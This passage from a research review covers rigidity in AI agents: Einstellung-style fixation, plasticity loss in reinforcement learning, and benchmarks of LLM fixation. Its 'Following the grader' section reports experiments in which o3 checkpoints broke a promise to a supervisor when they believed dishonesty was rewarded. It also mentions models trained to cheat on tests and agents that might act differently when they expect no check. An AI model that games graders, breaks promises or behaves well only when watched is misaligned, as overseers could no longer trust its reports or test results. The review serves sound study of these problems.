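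But the reconciliation is incomplete, because the chest results apply to extinction problems and give no reason to expect training to break a habit on critical problems. In the chest game, switching at the right moment earns more reward than persisting. When broad and narrow access earn equal rewards, an agent will not learn to prefer the narrow route, however many successful groups it trains on.

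The set-up is also far from a working AI agent. Its models use a templated language of 108 words and symbols and face one kind of conflict, in which a familiar tool has recently been failing. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested only GRPO and variants of it, and they expect the figure of 35 to be specific to their game.

The researchers also took a first look at the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, an open language model. They told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time, then measured how often it switched tools after one failure. The final model switched 95% of the time when its initial preference for the usual tool was weak and 74% when it was strong. Post-training, which included other methods besides reinforcement learning, had made switching more common. More switching isn't necessarily better. The formula above implies that when only one attempt remains, switching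 after one failure is the better choice only if at least 14% of the rules have changed, so an agent that always switches at once could depart from the evidence as much as one that never switches. The model could not play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to train it on them.

### Language models choosing between buttons

Larger models have been tested on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average payoffs. The agent has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that might be better. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave such tasks to Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, allowing 50 presses per task.

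The models had strong habits before the researchers trained them on the task. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average and the larger ones 65%, and they rarely tried a new one after the first ten presses. The smallest model also tended to repeat the choices in its history. When Schmied and colleagues showed it a record in which one button appeared over and over, it chose that button up to 96% of the time, even if it gave low rewards. This looks a lot like the effect of Luchins's practice problems, but reward can't have caused it. Schmied and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue whatever pattern it sees.

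Reinforcement learning weakened the copying. For records with up to ten repetitions, the share of choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high for records with many more. The number of different buttons the model tried dropped during the first 10,000 updates, which alone would have suggested that reinforcement narrows behaviour. It then recovered and was 12% higher after 30,000 updates.

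The training design probably mattered. Schmied and colleagues drew tasks from a pool of 512 bandits with different payoffs, so the model could not do well by always preferring the same button and had to use the payoffs it observed. Training on tasks that all reward one tactic does not push an agent to do this.

Even after training, the models explored too little. A bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. In a separate test, Schmied and colleagues had the agent try every button once at the start, and the 27-billion-weight model then performed nearly as well as a standard algorithm for such problems. Evidently the model could use information well but was poor at collecting it. This weakness doesn't show in the chest game, because the agent sees a key fail without having to explore. On a critical problem, the old method still works, so the agent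 will discover the simpler one only if it makes some effort to look.

A model can also work out the right choice and then not make it. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to calculate which button the standard algorithm would press. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but in most of those cases it still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

### Following the grader

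An agent can also follow evidence about what earns a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the program or model that scores an agent's work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training.

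A model that writes what its grader likes may simply be doing good work, so the researchers tested cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with someone else's. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, each copy will write in the style the grader prefers in its documents. In other pairs of copies, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

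Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding tests. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

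They also tested honesty with a coding task in which the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The figures below show how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
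|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more dishonest than the earlier one when it believed that dishonesty was to its advantage, and more honest when it believed that honesty was. Further training had therefore made its behaviour easier to change by changing its beliefs. If training had merely given it a habit of breaking promises, both copies would have broken them at similar rates.

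Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws a related distinction between exploiting a reward and reasoning about what a grader wants. A boat-racing agent with no concept of a grader earned points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, might decline to cheat on a coding test because it expects the grader to notice. The boat is the better example of entrenchment, since it would presumably keep circling if the points stopped, at least until more training changed its behaviour.

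The two can occur together. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to versions of two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in coding style towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 in the original, and 15 points in the trained version of Kimi K2.5, against 2 in the original. Training that rewarded a particular kind of cheating had also made the models more sensitive to graders on tasks that gave them no opportunity to cheat.

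How widely this applies is uncertain. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) did not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or may represent its grader only weakly. The invented documents may also have failed to influence its behaviour, since Højmark and colleagues found that their own models seldom recalled the planted facts in some environments. The two results are compatible, but for now the rise over training has been observed in only a single run of one company's model.

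Reward-seeking may itself be a higher-level habit. The tactic of working out what the grader rewards and doing it succeeds on a great many tasks, so reinforcement could entrench it while leaving the agent's individual actions flexible. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on it more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, which could help to test that expectation. If the expectation is right, training on more varied tasks might make an agent less likely to fixate on one tool or button but more likely to fixate on the grader. An agent fixated on the grader would probably use narrow access when it expected the grader to check and broad access when it didn't, so its behaviour in a test it recognised would be weak evidence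 of its behaviour elsewhere.

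## The view that rigidity comes from networks losing the ability to learn

The agents in the chest game learned to switch tools once switching had succeeded often enough during training, but this required networks that could still learn. After long training, some networks fail to learn a better policy even when the training data contains all the evidence needed for it. An agent that keeps using an old strategy may be doing so because its network has lost the ability to learn.

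Most of the evidence comes from agents that play video games or control simulated robots. These agents are far smaller than language models and usually learn differently. A typical agent has a network called a critic, which predicts how much future reward each action will bring. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so one step in the environment can contribute to many updates. The critic learns partly from its own predictions about the next step (bootstrapping), so its training targets change as it learns.

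### Primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "primacy bias" for an agent's tendency to overfit its earliest experience and make poor use of later experience. In the most extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot was learning to run with a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). After the robot had collected 100 data points, the researchers updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone, then resumed normal training. The robot had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

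No one would train an agent that way in practice, so the next experiment used a milder setting of nine updates per step instead of the usual one. This agent also did badly. To test whether it had simply collected bad data, the researchers gave all of its data to a fresh agent of the same design. The fresh agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, so the data were good enough but the first agent's network could not use them.

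This differs from the way a rare tactic disappears under GRPO, where the agent almost never tries the tactic and so has no success to learn from. In one run by Nikishin and colleagues, on a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, the agent made no progress even though about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal.

Their remedy was to reset the last few layers of the network to random weights at regular intervals, or the whole network if it was small, while keeping the replay buffer. Performance dropped after each reset, then usually recovered quickly and often exceeded its old level.

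They tested resets on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games with a small budget of play, and on robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. On the Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, resets raised the average score from 0.380 to 0.478. On the control tasks, where the maximum is 1,000, they raised SAC's score from 501 to 656, and that of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, and each method had its best settings. The benefit depended heavily on how many updates SAC made per step:

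| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Reusing the same data more often made the ordinary agent perform worse, and resets prevented most of the decline. At one update per step, resets lowered the average score, although the margins of error overlap. Resets apparently do some harm themselves, so they are worth using only if something is wrong with the network.

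The paper illustrates primacy bias with a guitarist who keeps using an awkward fingering after a friend has shown him a better one. That is close to the Einstellung effect, but the experiments measured scores and did not record which tactics the agents used. The failure of the robot that trained on 100 data points shows that early training can ruin later learning. It doesn't show that the robot kept a tactic because it had once worked, since the robot had never learned a good way to run.

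### What goes wrong inside a network

Researchers now usually treat primacy bias as one form of plasticity loss. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define it by comparing two networks. In simplified form:

plasticity loss = E(trained network) − E(fresh network)

Here E is the error remaining on a new task after both networks have had the same training on it. A positive value means the network's history has made it worse at learning. Forgetting is a separate problem, since a network can forget an old task and still learn new ones well.

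The main suspected cause of this loss is training data that keep changing. A reinforcement-learning agent encounters different situations whenever its policy changes, and bootstrapping also changes the critic's targets. Researchers have found several faults that tend to develop in networks under these conditions.

One is the dormant neuron. A common type of artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. When targets change, the resulting updates can push a neuron's total below zero for every input the network meets. A small change to its weights then makes no difference to the output, so training has no signal with which to revive it. The usual measure compares each neuron's average output with the average for its layer:

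sᵢ = (average output of neuron i) / (average output of all neurons in the layer)

The score sᵢ uses the absolute values of the outputs, and a neuron is dormant if sᵢ falls below a small threshold. As more neurons become dormant, less of the network is available for learning.

A second fault is falling feature rank. The last hidden layer represents each situation as a list of numbers, or features. If many features rise and fall together, the network has fewer independent ways to distinguish situations. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that account for almost all of the variation in the features. When it falls, very different situations get similar representations, and it is harder for the critic to assign them different values.

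Weights also tend to grow during training, which can slow learning even if every neuron is active. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Doubling the weights that feed such a layer leaves its output unchanged, so only the direction of those weights matters, and a step of a given length turns a long list of weights less than a short one. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, give the standard formula for the effective learning rate:

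α_eff = α / ‖θ‖

Here α is the step size the developer sets and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If α is 0.001 and the weights grow from a size of 10 to 40, the effective learning rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.000025, so the same change in behaviour takes about four times as many steps. This assumes an optimiser such as Adam, which takes steps of similar length however large the gradient is. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient also shrinks by a factor of four, so learning becomes sixteen times slower.

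The last fault concerns curvature, or how sharply the error bends as the weights move in a given direction. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, analysed a simplified network in which the error splits into independent parts, one for each direction. After K steps with learning rate η, the fraction of a part that remains is

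(1 − ηλ)ᴷ

where λ is the curvature in that direction. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a direction with a curvature of 1 loses more than 99.99% of its error. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 keeps about 90%. Spectral collapse is the state in which nearly all directions have become almost flat. The network can then learn a new task in the time available only if the task happens to depend on the few directions that still have some curvature.

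These faults probably worsen one another. Klein and colleagues describe a plausible sequence in which large, moving targets produce unstable gradients, which make the weights grow, and large weights lead to inactive neurons, low rank and worse performance. They present it as a hypothesis because most of the evidence linking the steps is correlational.

### From early overfitting to measurable faults

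Dohare and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, made the problem widely known outside reinforcement learning. They trained networks on long sequences of image tasks, such as telling one pair of object types apart and then another, and the networks became worse at learning new tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small share of the least useful neurons. Since these tasks involve no rewards and no agent collecting its own data, reinforcement cannot be the root cause of plasticity loss, though it can create the conditions for it.

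Klein and colleagues report that researchers have moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards measurable faults, such as dead neurons, growing weights and falling rank. Some Atari agents lose plasticity at ordinary replay rates, so heavy reuse of early data cannot be the whole cause, and Klein and colleagues conclude that it amplifies the problem.

Later work also changed the interpretation of the experiment with 100 data points. As the survey describes, Hussing and colleagues rescaled the critic's features to a fixed size and repeated this kind of extreme early training. Their agents could then match agents that had skipped it. The lasting harm probably came from a feedback loop that the rescaling controlled. In this loop, the critic overestimates the value of actions the agent has never tried, which produces large errors, larger weights and still larger overestimates.

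But the age of the data may still matter. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, point out that after k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the replay buffer. If the network has already fitted everything before it, the new data's contribution to the first gradient shrinks in the same proportion. The tenth episode has a weight of 10%, and the thousandth 0.1%. Wu and colleagues made the agent sample recent experience more often, which improved scores by 13.7% to 30.1%. Favouring old experience instead worsened both performance and their measure of plasticity.

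That supports part of the original intuition about primacy, but it also means some of the problem lies outside the network. The buffer would dilute new experience in the same way even if the network were healthy, and changing the sampling helps without any reset. The 1/k result also ignores moving targets, so it is exact only for the last step of an episode.

### Disagreement over causes and measures

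Prakash and colleagues argue that dormant neurons, low rank and large weights are different aspects of spectral collapse. In their experiments, curvature collapsed before networks began to fail at new tasks, and tasks that started with more usable directions ended with higher accuracy. They also considered a series of tasks in which networks recognise handwritten digits whose pixels are scrambled differently each time. They proved that, for an idealised, very wide network, scrambling leaves the geometry of learning unchanged, so the later tasks are no harder in themselves and the decline must come from the earlier training.

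They then tested a remedy, L2-ER, which combines a penalty on large weights (L2) with a reward for high effective rank (ER). The tests used the scrambled digits (Permuted MNIST), pairs of object types (Continual ImageNet), an image classifier that gains new categories over time (Incremental CIFAR), and a simulated robot on a surface whose friction keeps changing (Slippery Ant).

| Method | Where it failed to preserve plasticity |
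|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All four |
| Effective-rank term alone | All four |
| L2 penalty alone | Continual ImageNet |
| Continual backpropagation | Incremental CIFAR |
| Layer normalisation with L2 penalty | Permuted MNIST |
| Spectral regularisation | Incremental CIFAR |
| L2-ER | None |

The effective-rank term didn't help on its own, while the L2 penalty worked in three of the four settings. Much of L2-ER's success may therefore come from keeping the weights small, and the results don't establish that curvature is the root cause.

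Kastner and colleagues also use the term "spectral collapse", but for a problem in the weights. Each layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and training makes those amounts more unequal. A learning signal along a weakly stretched direction fades before it reaches earlier layers. To test this, they created networks with the same overall weight size but different numbers of strongly stretched directions. Those with fewer needed more training steps to fit a set of handwritten digits. Because the researchers set the inequality themselves, this result is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, at least for small networks.

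Their remedy, SingularClip, periodically limits how far each layer can stretch or shrink its input. They argue that limiting only the strongest direction is not enough, because the weak directions can keep weakening. But spectral regularisation, which mainly controls the strongest direction, preserved plasticity in three of the four settings Prakash and colleagues tried. The inequality may be real but too small to matter in many tasks.

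Researchers also disagree about what to measure. In their survey, Klein and colleagues recommend tracking the size of the weights, the size of the gradients and the largest curvature, but not dormant neurons or feature rank, which they consider probable side effects. Prakash and colleagues consider the whole range of curvatures more informative than the largest one. An Atari experiment described in the survey also gives a reason to doubt the largest curvature as a measure, because resets beat a method designed to reduce curvature even though the networks with resets had much higher curvature.

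Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, propose another measure, this one for teams of agents. They divide the size of a neuron's gradient by the size of its incoming weights, and call the neuron stagnant if the result, averaged over time, is less than a quarter of its layer's average. The measure is similar to the effective learning rate, but applied to individual neurons. A stagnant neuron can be highly active and still hardly change, so a count of dormant neurons can miss it.

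Liu and colleagues' clearest behavioural result came from training teams on a sequence of tasks and then returning them to the first, which they had once mastered. Given the same amount of training, the experienced networks failed to regain their old performance and did worse than networks starting from scratch. The researchers report that stagnant neurons track this decline better than dormant ones do. When they created stagnant neurons artificially by altering the gradients, errors rose. This is weak evidence that stagnant neurons cause the decline, since interfering with a neuron's gradients should slow learning under almost any theory.

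Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, conclude that no proposed indicator explains plasticity loss in every setting. They cite counterexamples by Lyle and colleagues in which the usual correlations disappear or reverse. Remedies also vary in their effects. According to the survey, layer normalisation greatly helps a simulated dog learn to run but worsens performance on another set of robot tasks. For now, comparing a network with a fresh one is a more trustworthy test of plasticity loss than any internal measure.

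### Why resets can help and restarts can hurt

Restarts had the opposite effect in the chest game. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that 9 of 10 runs succeeded with one restart, 7 with two, 5 with four and 3 with eight. With ten runs at each setting, the exact success rates are uncertain, but success clearly fell as restarts increased.

Stored experience probably explains much of the difference. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied the replay buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch every time. GRPO uses each group of attempts and then discards it, so everything a chest-game agent has learned is in its weights. A restart that replaces those weights erases the agent's progress towards the required number of successful groups. Suppose a run allows 80 successful groups, enough for about nine runs in ten to learn to switch. Splitting it into eight separate stretches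 leaves ten groups per stretch, which was enough in only about one run in ten.

Maheshwari and colleagues found the same weakness in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another algorithm that keeps no replay buffer. When they trained a simulated ant for 10 million steps, ordinary PPO improved and then declined, while the version with resets collapsed after each reset.

Their method, AltNet, shows that a reset can work without a buffer if the new network has another way to learn what the old one had learned. It keeps two networks, one that acts and one that learns from the first one's experience. At fixed intervals, the acting network is reset and the two swap roles, so a newly reset network never controls the agent. On the ant task, AltNet scored almost twice as high as ordinary PPO. On control tasks with a replay buffer, it averaged about 38% above SAC and 12% above SAC with ordinary resets.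 Shrinking the buffer from 1 million to 400,000 steps reduced its performance, which again suggests that retained experience is valuable.

But retained experience can't be the whole explanation, because SAC kept its buffer and its average score still fell when researchers reset it at one update per step. The other difference is whether the network was damaged before the reset. In the chest game, most runs learned even a rare switch when given a larger training budget, which would not have happened if their networks had lost the ability to learn. A restart therefore had no damage to repair and could only erase the agent's progress.

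If this is right, saving successful attempts and replaying them after each restart should remove most of the harm in the chest game, but training with restarts still shouldn't beat uninterrupted training. A clear benefit from restarts would suggest that those small networks had been losing plasticity after all.

### Does it happen in large language models?

Reinforcement learning on language models lacks several of the usual causes of plasticity loss. GRPO has no critic, and Klein and colleagues say that plasticity loss is concentrated in the critic when agents have separate policy and critic networks. GRPO also needs no bootstrapping, and it has no replay buffer, so new attempts aren't outnumbered by a growing store of old ones. Language models choose each next piece of text from a fixed set, which is a form of classification and tends to cause fewer problems than predicting unbounded rewards.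 Training runs are also often short. The runs in the chest game and in Kim and Barke's mathematics experiment lasted a few hundred updates, whereas the robot-control agents made a million or more.

Language models could still lose plasticity. PPO reuses far less old experience than SAC, but it still loses plasticity as its data change. The image classifiers that Dohare and colleagues studied also lost plasticity, although they had no critic. A developer who trains one model on a long sequence of different tasks creates conditions much like those in that study.

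Some indirect evidence suggests that heavily trained language models can still learn. When Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of o3 on invented documents about its grader, the late checkpoint's honesty changed much more than the early one's, which would be unlikely if the late checkpoint could no longer absorb new information. But learning facts from thousands of documents is easier than learning a rare tactic from occasional rewards, so this result rules out only a severe loss of the ability to learn.

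Long training runs sometimes include a "reset" that works quite differently from the resets in robot control. In their 2025 work on prolonged reinforcement learning, Mingjie Liu and colleagues periodically replaced the reference model, the fixed copy that the policy is penalised for straying from, with a recent version of the policy itself. The policy kept its weights and could move further from the base model, so any improvement could simply mean that the penalty had been too restrictive. However, they also cleared the optimiser's running record of past gradients, and Kastner and colleagues list out-of-date records of this kind among the causes of plasticity loss. Because Liu and colleagues made both changes together, their results can't show which one mattered.

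Very long pretraining can also make later training less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues reported that a model with a billion weights, pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text), did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive, so that fine-tuning damages abilities the model already has. This is almost the opposite of a network whose behaviour barely changes under training, although a developer might see the same disappointing result.

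The narrowing that Yue and colleagues, Zhou and others found in language models therefore doesn't yet count as plasticity loss. They showed that training made some solutions rarer, which the policy-gradient rule can do even in a network that still learns normally. To show plasticity loss, an experimenter would have to train the narrowed model and its base model on the same new method and find that the narrowed model learned it more slowly or less well. The base model is a fairer comparison than a randomly initialized network, which would first have to learn language.

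### Unable to learn, or able and not looking

Plasticity loss affects how much a network can learn from further training. The Einstellung effect concerns which method someone uses with the abilities they already have, as with the students who found the short method once Luchins had warned them. An AI agent with fixed weights could likewise know both the short and the long tactic and habitually choose the long one. Its network's ability to learn something new would not affect that choice.

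A network that has lost plasticity should be slow to learn many new things, including things unrelated to its old tactic, whereas an agent with an Einstellung effect should struggle mainly on problems that resemble the ones it practised. If a hint doesn't help, training may have suppressed the simpler method, or the network may be unable to learn it.

A technique called plasticity injection can help to tell these two apart. As Klein and colleagues describe, it freezes the last part of a critic and adds two new parts that initially cancel out:

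Q(s) = h(s) + h₁(s) − h₂(s)

Q(s) is the critic's prediction in situation s, and h is the frozen original. The new parts h₁ and h₂ start with identical random weights, but only h₁ can learn. The agent initially behaves exactly as before, but it has a fresh capacity to learn. If its performance then improves substantially under the same training, the old network had been limiting it. If the agent carries on as before, the cause probably lies in its rewards or in what it tries. Developers already give language models small trainable modules that have no effect at first, so a similar test should be practical for these models.

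The result would matter to a developer whose agent habitually takes administrator rights it doesn't need. If the network has lost plasticity, retraining may barely affect the habit, and the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint. But plasticity loss is no reason to expect that particular habit, because it would make a habit of taking only narrow access just as hard to change.

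## Whether language models miss simpler solutions

A network that can still learn and already knows a short method may use a long one anyway. To show that this is an Einstellung effect, an experimenter needs Luchins's critical problem, which both methods solve, and a control group that attempts it without first practicing the long method. Many tests of language models that mention the Einstellung effect lack one or the other. In most of them the familiar answer is wrong, so a model that gives it could be following habit or could simply not know the right answer.

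### Practice problems in the prompt

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tested two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o on twelve sums from a psychology experiment by Marci DeCaro. In the six shortcut sums, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, one number appears on both sides, so a solver can ignore it and add the other two. In the six complex sums, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add the three numbers on the left and subtract the one on the right. The models attempted each type either on its own or after worked examples of the other.

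The models took three steps to reach a correct answer in every condition when the prompt told them to reason step by step, and one step when it didn't. Haq and colleagues conclude that the extra steps reflect a mental set, since people usually solve the shortcut sums in one step. But the models also took three steps on shortcut sums when they had seen no complex ones, so practice on complex sums can't be the cause. The instruction is a much more likely cause. The complex sums also took three steps, so the count may be too coarse to show which method a model used.

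Worked examples usually raised accuracy, but three of the twelve answers in the paper's printed key are wrong. For 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, for example, the key gives 15 instead of 16. If the researchers graded against that key, a model that solved every problem correctly would score four out of six on the shortcut sums and five out of six on the complex ones. GPT-4o got exactly those scores, the highest in the results, when it reasoned step by step, so it may have made no mistakes.

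*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Luchins's design. For one part of the test, a language model wrote 350 long conversations in which an assistant solves problem after problem by the same laborious method. The last problem looks like the others but has a much shorter solution. The instructions for writing it required that the old method still work in principle, which makes it a critical problem. As a control, the tested models also answered the last problem without the earlier conversation.

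The conversation lowered the score of Gemini 3 Flash from 71% to 44%, and that of Qwen3-30B from 63% to 51%. Another model assigned these scores by rating each answer on correctness, format, relevance and efficiency, so they don't measure how often the models missed the short method. Some of the published examples are also extinction problems, which the familiar method can't solve. In one, the model has to make 24 from the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1 after a conversation in which ordinary arithmetic always worked. Ordinary arithmetic can't make 24 from these numbers, so the model has to think of using a factorial (4! = 24).

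A long conversation might also make answers worse regardless of its content. Wang and colleagues checked this in another part of the test, about old formatting rules that no longer apply, by removing the trap and keeping the rest of the history. The score was 92% with no history, 94% with the trap removed and 31% with the trap included. They report no such control for the practised methods. A good control would be an equally long conversation in which the assistant keeps changing its method.

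Wang and colleagues added a prompt warning, among other things, that earlier turns can lock a model into one way of solving problems. On a sample from the whole test, the prompt raised Gemini's score by 11.8 points and Qwen's by 4.2, somewhat under half of the drop the conversations had caused in each model's score. Luchins's warning to students, "Don't be blind", had a similar effect. Evidently the models could often have given the better answer but had not searched for it.

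This is probably the closest language-model equivalent of the jar experiment, and it does look like an Einstellung effect. But the models' weights never changed, and nobody rewarded them for using the long method. They picked it up from their prompts, much as Gemma2 copied whichever button filled its history. The result is therefore evidence that models imitate their prompts and has little bearing on what reinforcement does.

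### Tests in which the familiar answer is wrong

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this question, collected 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Players sort sixteen words into four groups, and the puzzles include red herrings, words that seem to belong together but don't. The study found that GPT-4 did significantly worse than the show's expert contestants, even when given up to ten solved examples, which didn't help. Each puzzle has only one correct solution, so falling for a red herring is an error and doesn't show that a model overlooked a simpler solution.

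GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models approach such puzzles differently. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used 31 recent puzzles of the same kind from the *New York Times* and found that many models wrote extremely long lists of possible categories even with their reasoning mode turned off. The blogger Shubham describes a test by the AI lab Ingram in which GPT-5 and other models did better on *Only Connect* questions the longer they reasoned, though the blog notes that the answers may have been in their training data. Still, working through many groupings is often the right approach to these puzzles, because it gives a model a fair chance of getting past a red herring.

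Two medical tests are based on the Einstellung effect. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which familiar cues point to a wrong answer. One question describes a patient with no brain who takes blood thinners, a standard clue to bleeding in the brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models available at the end of 2024 scored between 48% and 52%.

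The questions need only basic medical knowledge, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for the errors. But the questions have no matched versions in which the familiar answer is right, so it is hard to say how many errors the familiar cue caused. The models also saw worked examples of ordinary exam questions first, which could have encouraged them to answer in the usual way.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 matched pairs of diagnostic cases. Each pair has a control case and a "trap" case, in which the researchers replaced the key evidence so that a rival diagnosis became correct. GPT-5 repeated its original diagnosis on the trap case in 52% of the pairs where it had diagnosed the control case correctly. The figure was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

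Chen and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A model that narrowed a case down to those two and then picked at random would fall into the trap 50% of the time. So the rates show that the models make poor use of the decisive evidence, but only rates well above 50% suggest a bias towards the original diagnosis.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of where such a pull comes from. They changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles so that the trick was no longer needed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 85% of the originals right but only 51% of the altered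 versions. A group of 100 people did better on the altered versions, getting 81% of them right compared with 51% of the originals.

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Some altered riddles still have a clever answer that works, which the researchers counted as correct. Only these riddles are critical problems, because both the clever answer and the plain one work. Models used a trick in 50% of their answers to altered riddles. The trick failed in roughly 45% of all the answers and worked in about 5%, so the test mostly measures error.

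The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is consistent with a solution becoming harder to set aside the more often a model has read it. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so the results don't show whether it would have helped.

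### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested them on altered versions of well-known problems. They took 34 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 50 from MATH500, a standard test set, and added conditions that changed the solution and answer. They also wrote 80 variations on ten classic puzzles, each with a trivial answer.

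One puzzle asks for exactly three gallons of water from jugs that hold two, three, four and five gallons. The simple solution is to fill the three-gallon jug, but filling the five-gallon jug and pouring off two gallons also works, so this is a critical problem much like Luchins's own. Other items are extinction problems, such as a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and solved the usual puzzle. Jang and colleagues call overriding a stated condition in this way "reasoning rigidity".

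Several of the models can answer with or without extended reasoning. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct, first without it and then with it.

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Trivial puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 43 → 21 | 54 → 23 | 65 → 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43 → 30 | 47 → 31 | 68 → 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 → 47 | 36 → 32 | 73 → 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 → 46 | 50 → 48 | 66 → 66 |

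Both Qwen models did much worse when they reasoned at length, while Gemini hardly changed. Jang and colleagues emphasise a different score, which counts only the attempts in which the model seemed to understand the altered conditions. That score can overstate the performance of a model that understands fewer problems. On the puzzles, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored slightly below its non-reasoning counterpart by this measure, but solved more of the puzzles overall (38% against 30%).

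The mathematics results are somewhat suspect because three of the six sample problems printed in the paper are given a wrong answer or have no proper answer. For the equation (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, the key gives x = 3 and x = −1. But x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly gave only x = 3 would be marked wrong. If extended reasoning helps a model catch such errors, some of what looks like rigidity is correct mathematics. This objection applies less to the puzzles, but they are 80 variations on ten themes, so they amount to fewer than 80 independent tests.

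Jang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer at once.

| Reasoning allowed | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
| No added limit | 30% | 73% |

The same weights produced all of these results, so the network could solve more of the altered problems than it normally did. Its reasoning often led it away from the correct answer. In a separate analysis of the reasoning text, wrong attempts moved closer to the original problem's solution as they went on. A hint that the question contained no mistakes also helped, and the best version of the hint raised the score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 43%. By the earlier distinctions, this model can find the short solution but doesn't settle on it.

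Shorter reasoning isn't always better, however. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 27% of the altered MATH500 problems at its lowest effort setting and 39% at its highest.

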